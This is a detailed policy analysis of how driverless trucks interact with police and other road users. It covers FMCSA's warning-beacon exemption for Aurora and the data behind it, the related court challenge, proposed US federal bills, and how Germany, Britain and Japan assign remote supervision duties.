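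Supporters' best reply is that police pursuits kill people. The San Francisco Chronicle counted more than 3,300 deaths in American police chases between 2017 and 2022. Those deaths are a strong argument for stopping fleeing cars remotely, but a weak one for doing the same to driverless trucks, because an ADS that recognises a patrol car pulls over. Remote stopping would still be useful if the software failed, the truck missed the patrol car's lights, or someone took control of the truck to use it as a weapon.

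American constitutional law treats a traffic stop as a seizure, and since *Delaware v. Prouse* in 1979 an officer has generally needed reasonable suspicion to stop an individual driver. A remote stop takes so little effort that officers might use it more freely. Stopping a driverless freight truck intrudes on the carrier's property, which is less serious than detaining a person but still needs a legal reason. Officials could also use geofencing to keep vehicles away from a protest. The statutory definition of an emergency formally limits this, but section 38751 does not require anyone to record or publish the messages, so outsiders would struggle to find out whether officials had misused geofencing. A public log, with a delay where an investigation needs one, would be an inexpensive safeguard.

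The most important choice is whether police can control a truck directly or have to go through the company. Direct control saves the time it takes to reach staff, but the United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and a login stolen from any one of them could halt trucks across the country. Going through the company adds perhaps a minute, but it lets someone who can see the road around the truck question an odd request. It fails if nobody answers, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

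Police would then have to stop the truck physically. Officers on Interstate 280 could block a robotaxi with their own cars, but few would want to do that with a loaded truck. Companies therefore have another reason to keep a separate way to stop a truck whose ADS has failed. They should require two staff members to approve its use, so that one intruder or one mistake cannot halt the fleet.

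## How a driverless truck warns others of danger

A truck that has pulled over is a danger to the traffic behind it, whether it stopped for a patrol car, a caller's report or an order from its control room. A human driver would get out and put warning triangles on the road. A driverless truck has nobody to do that, and US regulators took more than three years to settle what it may do instead.

### The rule for a stopped truck

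When a commercial truck stops on the road or shoulder for any reason other than a necessary traffic stop, federal rule 49 CFR 392.22 requires the driver to switch on the hazard lamps immediately. The driver must then put out three warning devices as soon as possible and within ten minutes, in positions that depend on the road. A companion rule allows three reflective triangles or at least six fusees, which are burning red flares.

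| Where the truck stops | Where the devices go |
|---|---|
| Two-way road | One about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side; one 100 feet behind; one 100 feet in front |
| Divided or one-way road | One within 10 feet of the rear on the traffic side; one 100 feet behind; one 200 feet behind |
| Within 500 feet of a curve, hilltop or other obstruction | The device on that side goes 100 to 500 feet from the truck, towards the obstruction |

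At 65 mph a vehicle covers 100 feet in about one second, 200 feet in two and 500 feet in just over five. A driver who first notices a warning triangle as he passes it has almost no time left, so he needs to see it from farther back. If he can see it from 500 feet and it stands 200 feet behind the truck, he gets his warning 700 feet from the trailer, or 7.3 seconds before he reaches it.

A lamp on the cab is about 60 feet in front of the trailer's rear doors, so it has to be visible from 760 feet to give the same 7.3 seconds. On a straight road at night, a bright flashing lamp can probably be seen easily from that distance. Around a bend or over a hill, the road may hide the lamp, however bright it is.

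Triangles have a weakness too, because somebody has to put them out. At 1,500 vehicles an hour, 250 pass in the ten minutes the rule allows for placing them. On a motorway, the driver walks 200 feet along the shoulder beside that traffic and back.

### The 2023 application and the evidence behind it

In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which still had a trucking division, asked FMCSA to let them and "similarly situated companies" use flashing amber beacons on driverless trucks instead of placing warning devices on the road. The beacons would be mounted on the cab, no lower than the top of the mirrors, and would face forwards and backwards. By law, FMCSA can grant an exemption only if it would likely be at least as safe as the rule.

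The companies supported their application with two studies from 2022. For Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 drivers, half by day and half by night, approach a stopped truck on a test track. The truck was on the shoulder, in their lane and on the shoulder after a curve. The researchers recorded whether the drivers detected the truck, recognised that it was stopped and responded. They concluded that drivers preferred beacons for signalling a stopped truck.

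In Aurora's study, staff parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas, first with beacons and then with triangles. They used the truck's sensors to record whether passing vehicles slowed or moved over. More than 7,000 vehicles went by, and their drivers did not know about the study. Similar shares of drivers responded to each device, at similar distances.

FMCSA rejected the companies' exemption application in December 2024, and *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024) gives its reasons. FMCSA found the proposed device too vaguely defined, since the companies wanted permission for "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The exemption would have covered every present and future operator in the country, without the controls FMCSA needed to monitor them. The beacons were only on the cab, and the evidence on how well drivers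 could see them from behind was inconclusive.

The agency also examined the data. On the track by day, 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck with beacons after the curve, compared with 12 of 12 for triangles. Of the drivers who said which device better signalled a stopped truck, eight in ten chose triangles, which seems inconsistent with the study's conclusion. In Aurora's study, beacons drew 2.75% more responses overall but fewer in five of the eight combinations of road and lighting. The whole comparison included only about 64 minutes of beacon time.

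Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If the two devices worked equally well, all three misses at the curve would still occur with the beacons about one time in nine by chance, and beacons would do worse in at least five of the eight scenarios more than a third of the time. FMCSA had a stronger point when it complained that the curves seemed gentle. One had a posted limit of 75 mph, so neither study provides much evidence about a blind bend.

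The best criticism was that neither study included a stopped truck with no beacons or triangles, which is a serious gap when judging whether beacons work. Drivers may move over because they see a large truck with its hazard lamps flashing. In that case, beacons and triangles would score the same even if neither had any effect.

It is less serious for the legal test, which requires only that beacons be as safe as triangles, so a beacon that does nothing would pass if triangles also do nothing. Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, made a similar point in Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025). He argued that FMCSA had rejected the companies for lack of evidence while conceding that it had none for its own rule.

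In January 2025 FMCSA announced a study of whether warning triangles "meaningfully" improve safety, and it was still taking comments on the plan a year later, according to CDLLife's *FMCSA advances study on whether warning triangles behind stopped semi trucks ‘meaningfully’ improve safety* (2026). The study was meant to provide baseline data for decisions on exemptions like Aurora's, but no results seem to have been published so far.

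### The lawsuit and the waivers

Aurora sued in January 2025. Reason reports that Waymo also sued, though other accounts mention only Aurora. The Trump administration at first kept defending the denial. On 9 October 2025, a few days after the Senate confirmed Derek Barrs as its head, FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver. Aurora agreed to drop the case, as it announced in *An update on warning beacons*.

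The waiver fixed some of the faults FMCSA had found a year earlier. It required carriers to report how the beacons performed and any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been. It excluded tankers and trucks pulling two or three trailers. Other Level 4 operators could use it if they notified FMCSA and certified certain facts, as Kodiak did.

FMCSA kept renewing the waiver, most recently for 10 July to 9 October 2026 (*Waiver of Warning Device Requirements*, 2026). A company that plans to buy hundreds of trucks cannot rely for long on permission that expires every three months, and in April 2026 Aurora asked for permission lasting five years.

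### What ten hours of beacons can show

Aurora based its new application on the same two studies and on its experience under the first waiver. From 10 October 2025 to 9 January 2026, 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles and had their beacons on for nearly ten hours in total, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption From Aurora* (2026). Aurora reported no faults and no collisions involving a truck stopped with its beacons on.

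The half a million miles are weak evidence about beacons, since the beacons were off for almost all of them. Only the ten hours are relevant, and we would expect no crash in that time whether or not beacons work. If passing traffic hit a truck with no warning device once in every 10,000 hours on the shoulder, the chance of a crash in ten hours would be one in a thousand. (The 10,000 is invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real figure.)

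To be 95% confident that beacons do better than that invented rate, Aurora would need about 30,000 hours of beacon use without a crash. Its trucks had their beacons on for about one hour per 50,000 miles, so reaching 30,000 hours would take 1.5 billion miles. A thousand trucks each driving 150,000 miles a year would need ten years, twice the length of the exemption.

The record is a little more informative about whether the beacons switch on. If the average stop lasted half an hour, the ten hours covered 20 stops. Even with no failures in 20 stops, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

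A stopped truck can collect much better evidence than this. In the 2022 study, Aurora's sensors measured how passing drivers reacted. At 1,500 vehicles an hour, the ten hours would have yielded about 15,000 reactions, twice as many as in that study. Aurora does not appear to have published any such data from the waiver period. If FMCSA required it for every stop, along with the road layout and the weather, the agency could find out within a year or two how beacons perform on bends and in rain, which crash reports alone will probably never show.

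### The five-year exemption

FMCSA granted the exemption on 7 October 2026, two days before the last waiver ran out, and it lasts until 7 October 2031. It covers Aurora and any other Level 4 operator that notifies the agency and meets the conditions. Kodiak has said it will do so, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

The beacons must flash amber to the front and rear, meet a brightness standard and have a redundant power supply. They must come on as soon as possible, and no later than five minutes after the truck stops, and stay on with the ordinary hazard lamps. A carrier must report a crash within five days if the beacons were on or should have been, and must also file a report every year. The exemption does not cover passengers or hazardous loads, and each truck must stay within its operational design domain, according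 to *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026).

The five-minute limit is half what a human driver gets, but it is oddly long for beacons that a computer switches on. The 2023 applicants told FMCSA that their beacons would activate immediately, so a limit of a few seconds would have put no extra burden on the companies and would have warned the first hundred or so drivers to pass.

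FMCSA also judged the visibility evidence more favourably than it had in 2024. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los triángulos de advertencia* (2026) reports that the agency found drivers began to brake or change lanes further from the truck when they saw beacons, and that at night they braked earlier and passed more slowly. The agency acknowledged that no evidence shows triangles substantially improve drivers' reaction times.

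The tighter conditions address the 2024 complaints about vaguely specified equipment and missing controls. The doubts about curves, weather and different trailers largely remain, because the ten hours under the waiver could not have settled them. FMCSA would have done better to finish its own study of triangles first, or to grant a two-year exemption and renew it once the data were in.

### Objections from truckers and safety groups

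FMCSA received 402 comments on the application. Supporters included the American Trucking Associations and Waymo. The truckers' association OOIDA, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, and the Truck Safety Coalition, which represents crash victims and their families, opposed it. Land Line reports that the coalition called the exemption "regulatory malpractice".

OOIDA argued that two studies done in a few places could not represent the curves, hills, weather and trailers that trucks meet across the country. It pointed out in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) that a driver who stops near a bend must put a warning device up to 500 feet away, towards the bend. A lamp bolted to the cab cannot be placed there. Michael Eaton, who also wrote to FMCSA, said the core function of triangles is "not simply visibility, but advance warning distance".

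The association had already raised the other difficulty, a loss of power, in 2023. It wrote that triangles and flares do not depend on the truck's electronics and that the companies had described no backup, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026). The redundant power supply partly addresses this problem, but it would not help after a crash that wrecks the cab or turns the truck over.

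FMCSA replied that triangles fail as well. They get knocked over, drivers put them in the wrong place, and a driver hurt in the crash cannot put them out. The agency said it had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). It also had no data suggesting that they fail less often, and the law requires the applicant to show equal safety.

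The reply is reasonable for a truck on its side, because this is rare and a human driver may well be unable to help. Federal rules require reflective tape on a trailer's sides and rear, which helps drivers see it when it has no power. But if the trailer is lying across a lane, approaching drivers may see only its roof or underside, which usually have no tape.

Stops near bends and hilltops are much more common, and FMCSA's reply does not address them. The ADS could often avoid such stops, because it has a map and can drive a little further to a straight stretch if the fault allows. FMCSA could have met much of OOIDA's objection with a condition that trucks not stop within 500 feet of a curve or crest when they have any alternative.

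One clear advantage of beacons is that nobody has to walk along the shoulder. FMCSA has suggested that it may consider them for trucks with drivers too, which would need a separate rule. A House bill described in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) would go further and write cab beacons into law.

### The Seventh Circuit case

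Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by cargo van, petitioned the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit on 8 September 2026 to overturn the waivers. He argued that his work in Texas and Oklahoma puts him in danger from Aurora's trucks stopped without warning triangles, and that his van is much lighter than they are.

FMCSA answered that he had no standing. A person suing in federal court needs a concrete injury or an imminent threat of one, and the agency called it speculative that he might meet a disabled Aurora truck on an occasional trip and crash because it had beacons instead of triangles. This argument is strong under current law, but it leaves almost nobody able to challenge the waivers before a crash.

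The court refused on 5 October to suspend the waiver. Giannoulias asked it the same day to reconsider, saying that a current Aurora employee had supplied internal communications, procedures and videos about the company's operations and employee safety. Aurora, which was not a party, asked the court on 7 October to seal the material as proprietary. Both motions were pending on 8 October, and no later ruling seems to have been reported.

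The waiver he challenged expired the next day. The exemption is a separate order, so he would probably need a new petition to challenge it. The employee's material could matter more to FMCSA than to the court, but nobody outside the case can judge that while the material is not public.

### Warnings from a truck that is still moving

A truck that detects trouble ahead can warn the traffic behind it long before it stops. Truck drivers who come upon the end of a queue often slow early and switch on their hazard lamps. If the truck is still moving at 25 mph, a driver following at 65 mph closes the gap at 40 mph. If that driver notices the truck from 500 feet, they have 8.5 seconds to react, instead of the five they would have if it were stopped.

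Every driverless truck shows brake lamps when it slows, because the brakes activate them. Hazard lamps come on while the truck is moving only if the ADS activates them. Kodiak's trucks use them when pulling over for police. No developer seems to have published a full list of the other situations in which its trucks use them, and the list cannot be the same everywhere because some states restrict hazard lamps on a moving vehicle.

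A driverless truck can also sound its horn. Waymo's cars use theirs, and in 2024 a group of them kept people in San Francisco awake by honking at each other in a car park. Truck developers have said little about whether their trucks will honk at a car that drifts into the truck's lane. In Aurora's sideswipe, the ADS planned to avoid the other car by moving onto the shoulder, which would not have warned the car's driver.

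A driverless truck that meets a wrong-way driver at night can get out of the way, but the vehicles behind it, including the company's other trucks, need to know too. Waymo has said that its cars report road changes they discover to its operations centre and the rest of the fleet. Trucks that share a route would benefit even more from this, since the next truck may be ten minutes behind.

Waymo's closed-lane incidents in Phoenix show the limits of sharing alerts across a fleet. Eight days after the first incident, its vehicles made the same mistake five more times. A vehicle that does not recognise that it has entered a closed lane cannot warn the others, and vehicles in the same fleet usually have the same recognition failures.

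The truck's company can also call 911. Remote staff can see the camera feed and the truck's exact position, so they could give a dispatcher the road, direction and perhaps a number plate, and do it better than most motorists. But the companies' published plans cover calls from police and fire crews, and none seems to describe when staff will report somebody else's dangerous driving.

A person should check the video before any of these calls. For a wrong-way driver, the check can take just a few seconds. If a fleet drives 100,000 miles a day and its software wrongly flags a drunk driver once every 10,000 miles, automatic calls would send dispatchers ten false reports a day from one company. Drivers may also object to trucks that film them and report them to police. A company could limit the calls to immediate dangers, such as a wrong-way vehicle, a fire or a person on the carriageway, and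 leave speeding to the police.

A radio warning would reach the nearest drivers fastest, but hardly any American cars have a receiver for it. The digitally signed messages in the American standard can include flags for hard braking, a flat tyre and a disabled vehicle, so a stopped truck could warn cars around a bend, where drivers cannot see a cab beacon.

Companies such as HAAS Alert have a more immediate substitute. HAAS Alert sends warnings of emergency vehicles and roadside hazards over mobile networks to navigation apps and some cars' dashboards. Its 2023 comment to FMCSA took no side on beacons but noted that weather, curves and hills limit every warning that depends on a line of sight. The company has a commercial interest in this point, but the point is correct. A driverless truck's computer has data on where and why the truck stopped, and the truck's company could publish that data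 within seconds. FMCSA could have made this a condition of the exemption.

| Warning | Who receives it | Use on driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Cab beacons, once stopped | Drivers who can see the cab | In use by Aurora; Kodiak has signed up |
| Brake lamps | Drivers behind | In use |
| Hazard lamps while moving | Drivers nearby | Kodiak, when pulling over for police; other uses unclear |
| Horn | Drivers and people nearby | Fitted; no published account of when the ADS sounds it |
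| Alert to the company's other vehicles | The fleet | Waymo reports it for its cars; little public detail for trucks |
| Call to 911 | Police, fire and ambulance | Possible through remote staff; no published procedure for other people's driving |
| Direct radio message | Vehicles with a receiver | No operator appears to claim it |
| Alert to navigation apps | App users on that road | Available commercially; no operator appears to claim it |

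### Lamps and displays that show a vehicle is automated

Other drivers may also want to know, before anything goes wrong, that a truck has no driver. The motorist with the burning wheel would then call 911 at once instead of sounding her horn. The proposed signal is a lamp in cyan, a blue-green colour no other road signal uses. Engineers avoided green and red because people could take them as permission to go or an order to stop, and blue because many police cars use it. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz got approval to use turquoise lamps of this kind on its automated cars in California and Nevada.

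In October 2026 NHTSA proposed a national standard for the colour, position and visibility of these marker lamps, and for when they light up. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that the lamps would be optional and that the agency would take comments until 26 November. A common colour would improve on the present situation, where a lit lamp means automation is on in one company's trucks and off in another's. But if some manufacturers do not fit the lamp, a motorist cannot assume that a truck with a dark cab roof has somebody inside.

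In a comment on the proposal, Maxim Vovenko worried that drivers who knew a truck was automated would exploit it, perhaps by cutting in front of it or braking sharply and expecting it to give way. This is plausible, since drivers have less reason to fear retaliation from an automated truck than from a human trucker. Cutting in front of a truck that needs about 540 feet to stop is also far more dangerous than cutting in front of a robotaxi.

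The few experiments on marking automated vehicles have found little effect. In a 2020 driving simulator study by Tanja Fuest and colleagues, 40 people encountered automated vehicles on a German motorway at roadworks, in a traffic jam and during a lane change. The vehicles kept strictly to the rules, and each person met them both with and without a marking. The marking made no difference to how closely people followed, when they changed lanes or how disturbing they found the vehicles.

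The researchers suggested that cautious driving alone may have shown people that the vehicle was driverless. They also warned that people might adapt after repeated encounters, which one simulator session cannot show. Drivers who share Interstate 45 with the same trucks every week would have many chances to adapt. NHTSA could test this concern by using the trucks' recordings to compare how often cars cut in front of marked and unmarked trucks on one route.

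Displays can also tell people what a vehicle is about to do. Most research on these displays concerns pedestrians crossing in front of cars. In a 2019 virtual reality study by Koen de Clercq and colleagues, 28 people held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. When the car was giving way, they felt safer if it had a display, such as the word "WALK", than if it had none.

That result depends on the display being right. Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested a wrong display in a walk-in simulator, after people had learned to trust it as a sign that the car would yield. When the display came on and the car did not stop, some of them stepped out. Trucks should be very careful about signalling that it is safe to go, because people may stop checking for themselves.

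A display that reports a danger carries less risk of misleading drivers, since one who slows down for a false warning loses only a little time. In 2015 Samsung built a prototype trailer in Argentina with screens on its rear doors that showed the road ahead of the truck, so that drivers behind could see whether it was safe to overtake. The same screens could show a stopped queue or a lane closure. They would also put the warning at the back of the trailer, where the following driver is looking and the cab's beacons and marker lamps are hardest to see. But the trailer often belongs to someone other than the company operating the truck, and few owners will fit screens for that company's benefit.

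## How federal bills and other countries assign the same duties

Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix passes through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and a truck route from Hamburg to Milan would pass through three countries. In each state or country, an officer who signals a truck to stop needs to know whether it must obey, whether the company must keep a named person within reach, whether that person can stop the truck, and who pays if it doesn't stop.

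US federal law at the end of 2026 covers only whether the truck must obey an officer, and only indirectly. 49 CFR 392.2 requires commercial trucks to follow the traffic laws of the place they are driving through, including each state's duty to obey officers. No federal rule requires a driverless truck's operator to have an emergency line, a control room or a stop command. Congress and the two safety agencies were working on several proposals during 2026, but none became law.

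### Three bills in Congress

The bill that covers trucks is the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill with a section on automated commercial vehicles. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) summarise that section in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite the title, only the House transportation committee has passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May.

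The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. A manufacturer would have to show, through a safety case, that its truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Trucks carrying hazardous loads that require a placard would need a person on board.

Its rules on remote staff are stricter than California's. Remote drivers, and remote assistants who do certain parts of the driving, would need a truck driver's qualifications and licence. Their time monitoring a truck would count as driving time, and they would have to work in the United States.

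If the bill covered Aurora's specialists, the company would have to start requiring commercial licences and possibly shorten its 12-hour shifts. Aurora could argue that its specialists only give advice and do none of the driving. The bill would therefore need to distinguish clearly between advising and driving, which California has also struggled to do.

The summary by Peters and colleagues mentions no emergency telephone line and no power for remote staff to stop a truck. An advisory committee that includes police and truck safety officials would recommend further standards, such as tests of the ADS's abilities and a limit on how many trucks one person may be responsible for. The department would also have to publish automated trucks' safety violations in an existing complaints database. Customers and insurers would then have a public tally, which California's notice system does not guarantee.

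The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover all automated vehicles, including trucks, and NHTSA would enforce it. Under the discussion draft of 5 January, a safety case must show that the automated driving system can detect and respond to emergency vehicles and personnel, and comply with local traffic law. The company must also have a plan for detecting false commands to its vehicles, which would cover commands from an impostor who got into the control system.

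The draft gives a stop command only to people inside the vehicle. A vehicle designed to carry passengers and run only without a driver must let its passengers tell the ADS to stop safely. A cargo vehicle with no seats needs no such control, and NHTSA could not require it to have a steering wheel or pedals. The draft would not help a fire crew facing a stranded Einride truck. One clause would make the ADS the legal driver while it is engaged, but that clause is in square brackets, so it was not settled.

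The draft's reporting rules also leave out failures that don't cause a crash. Manufacturers would report crashes that involve, for example, a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a tow or a police report, but they would not have to report a truck that ignored an officer's signal or held up an ambulance without hitting anything.

The third bill, Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, deals most directly with police and fire crews. It would apply several of California's ideas nationwide, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a summary by Kara Fischer of the law firm Holland & Knight. Starting 90 days after the bill became law, companies would need a 24-hour hotline that responds within 30 seconds. Officials could send notices that keep vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply.

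Companies would also have to send every first responder agency in their area a response guide and a rescue sheet, and update them within five days of any important change. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how the vehicles support responders. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, which neither NHTSA's letter of July 2026 nor California's notice of noncompliance carries. As Fischer describes it, the bill does not require that remote staff be able to immobilise the vehicle, as California does, so the NHTSA standards would have to add that requirement.

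### What the bills would take from the states

The SELF DRIVE draft would stop a state from banning, "in whole or in part", the manufacture, sale or introduction into interstate commerce of an automated vehicle whose maker has developed a safety case. States could not demand their own crash reports. But they could enforce rules identical to the federal ones, and injured people could still sue under common law.

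That wording mentions making and selling vehicles but not driving them, so it would probably leave an officer's power to stop a truck untouched. The draft also requires the ADS to comply with local traffic law. California's permit conditions are more open to challenge. A company would argue that requiring 500,000 test miles before a truck may run without a driver is a partial ban on selling it, because nobody will buy a truck under that condition.

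If a court agreed, California officers could still issue notices of noncompliance, but the DMV would have much less to threaten a company with.

The truck bill is milder. It would apply the existing law on pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, to automated trucks. Under 49 USC 31141, the federal government can review a state's truck safety rules. A state can keep a rule stricter than the federal one unless the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. California's dedicated emergency line would probably pass that test, but its limit on driverless trucks on 25 mph streets might not.

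Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress in July for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. A company could then choose federal supervision to avoid a strict state's laws, which would be the worst outcome for officers in that state.

### Where the federal proposals stood at the end of 2026

The SELF DRIVE Act advanced by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) attributes the vote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) records a subcommittee meeting, and The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill as forwarded to the full committee. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her name and voted no, but said she still expected a bipartisan law.

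The truck bill did better in committee but never reached a vote of the full House, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). Congress had extended the old highway law until 11 December and looked likely to extend it again. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the House transportation committee, has said he would not be "starting from scratch", according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). The truck section therefore has a fair chance of coming back.

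Even if Congress passed the bill as soon as mid-2027, its two-year deadline would put the safety standard in mid-2029. Based on Aurora's forecasts, thousands of its trucks could already be running by then.

FMCSA has been working on its own rule for longer. It asked for public comment in May 2019 through *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019). It planned to publish a proposed rule in December 2024, according to Land Line's *Automated driving system proposal slated for 2024* (2024), and later moved the date to August 2026. At the end of October, Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) still listed the proposal as forthcoming.

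The proposal would cover the operation, inspection, repair and maintenance of automated trucks, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). It could settle who does the checks that current rules assign to a driver, such as inspecting the load at mile 50. The department's national strategy of 3 September lists the proposed rule as a priority but changes no regulation by itself.

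NHTSA has started work on standards for what an ADS must be able to do. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promises the first safety standards for automated vehicles' competency. According to the Office of Management and Budget's federal rule-making agenda, NHTSA expects to identify behaviours that need testing, with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) describes the planned first step as an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes a rule. FMCSA issued such a notice in 2019 and had still not published a proposal seven years later.

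NHTSA's guidance should arrive sooner but will not be binding. A workshop on 1 and 2 December was to cover the guidance's status, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). In June the agency withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary safety programme proposed by the Biden administration, according to Covington (2026). The industry had suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme was too weak.

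### One national rule or fifty

Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican behind the SELF DRIVE Act, says it would fill gaps in the rules on public and passenger safety (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). An industry group that represents Waymo and others has lobbied for the bill despite union opposition (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026).

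The argument for uniform rules is stronger for trucks than for robotaxis, which rarely leave one city. A long-haul truck can come under three different legal definitions of its operator in a day. Uniform rules would also give police one way to reach any company. Some states have not yet decided what rules they want. Land Line reports that Pennsylvania's House has voted to have a commission study driverless vehicles and report within a year.

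The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, opposed the SELF DRIVE draft in January. Testifying for the group, Brooks (2026) objected that companies could start commercial service without public notice or even a minimal federal safety evaluation. This matches the draft, which has the manufacturer develop its own safety case and hand it over only if the department asks. Brooks also objected to crash reporting requirements weaker than NHTSA's current ones and to the loss of accountability to state and local governments.

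Companies can already run driverless trucks in Texas with no federal safety case. The truck bill would add one, though late. Both points weaken Streetsblog USA's criticism that the bill would lead to a rapid rollout of "untested" vehicles.

Both sides are partly right, because they are arguing about different rules. Congress should set national rules for equipment and communication, such as the emergency line, the response time, the lamps and the format of a geofencing message, because differences between states in these rules help nobody. States should keep the power to restrict a company whose trucks disobey state officers, because states see the violations. At the end of 2026, only states had binding rules on how quickly a company must answer an emergency call, so removing those rules before a federal one exists would leave officers with no binding rule on response time.

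### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas, and an ordinance followed in 2022. The law requires a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person. The supervisor does not drive and need not watch the vehicle continuously, but must be able to deactivate it while it is running and to approve manoeuvres it proposes.

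Under section 1e of the Act, the vehicle must obey the traffic rules by itself. If it could continue only by breaking one, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it must stop in a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. It must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. So far this resembles the exchange that Aurora and Motional described to Senator Markey.

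The German rule goes further on deactivation. The supervisor must be able to switch off the autonomous function at any time, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition at the safest place it can reach. A supervisor who believed the caller could therefore order the truck with the burning wheel off the road even if its sensors detected nothing. The truck would have to stop, but its software could choose where, which avoids most of the danger of a remote brake.

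The Act also requires a stable radio link, protected against interference. If the link breaks, the vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition. This ensures that somebody can always stop a moving truck, which Aurora's plan to keep trucks running through network failures does not. But the rule also makes trucks stop wherever coverage is poor, so an American version would need to allow for short gaps.

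German police can direct driverless vehicles under their ordinary traffic powers. Section 36 of the road traffic regulations requires road users to follow officers' signs and directions, which override all other rules. A driverless vehicle must comply because the Act requires it to follow the same rules as a driver. The Act sets no deadline for a supervisor to answer a police call, so California is stricter on that point.

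The vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, must make sure that somebody does the supervisor's job. Authorities can withdraw the vehicle's permit or the approval of its operating area, and fine people who breach their own duties under the ordinance. The supervisor is not liable as a driver for every mistake the software makes. The keeper is liable to victims without proof of fault, and the cap on compensation for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million, twice the usual limit.

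Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. With official permission, a person at a control station may drive a vehicle on public roads with nobody behind the wheel. That person is legally the driver and has a driver's duties, so it is clear who must obey an officer's order. A German company whose staff can both deactivate an autonomous truck and steer it remotely would have to know which set of rules applied at each moment.

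### Britain's licensed operator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two roles, and one company may hold both. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. For a journey with no "user in charge", meaning nobody in the vehicle who could be asked to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the trip and is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems.

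Britain has the neatest solution to the lack of a driver. The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes "a person driving" stop when a uniformed constable requires it, so it doesn't help when nobody is driving. Under the 2024 Act, broadly, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if its behaviour would have been an offence had a person been in control. To be authorised, it must be able to travel with an acceptably low risk of committing one. A regulator does not need to prove that anybody wilfully disobeyed, as a Texas prosecutor would.

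The Act also covers stopping and seizing automated vehicles, and makes it an offence to use one on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. If a truck ignores an officer, the regulator can order the companies to make improvements, impose civil penalties on them, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds it, commits a crime, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured.

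The Act has a sound structure for punishing companies but so far provides very little for police officers at the roadside. The details depend on secondary rules. The government plans to have the whole scheme in place in the second half of 2027, and freight companies are unlikely to get an operator's licence before then. It brought forward pilots of passenger services to 2026, but these do not cover lorries. Until the licensing rules are published, nobody can tell how many vehicles one person may oversee, how fast an operator must answer the police, or whether its staff must be able to stop a moving lorry.

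### Japan's supervisor

Japan has allowed driverless Level 4 operation since 1 April 2023, when amendments to its Road Traffic Act took effect. An operator needs permission from the prefecture's public safety commission and must follow an approved plan. It must also appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or watches it through remote equipment.

A remote supervisor must check that this equipment works, and end the automated operation immediately if it does not. When an operation ends and the vehicle has stopped, the supervisor must find out whether, for example, police are giving directions or an emergency vehicle needs to pass, and do what is necessary to comply. The law therefore allows for software that cannot always respond to an officer in the road, and makes the supervisor responsible for taking over when that happens.

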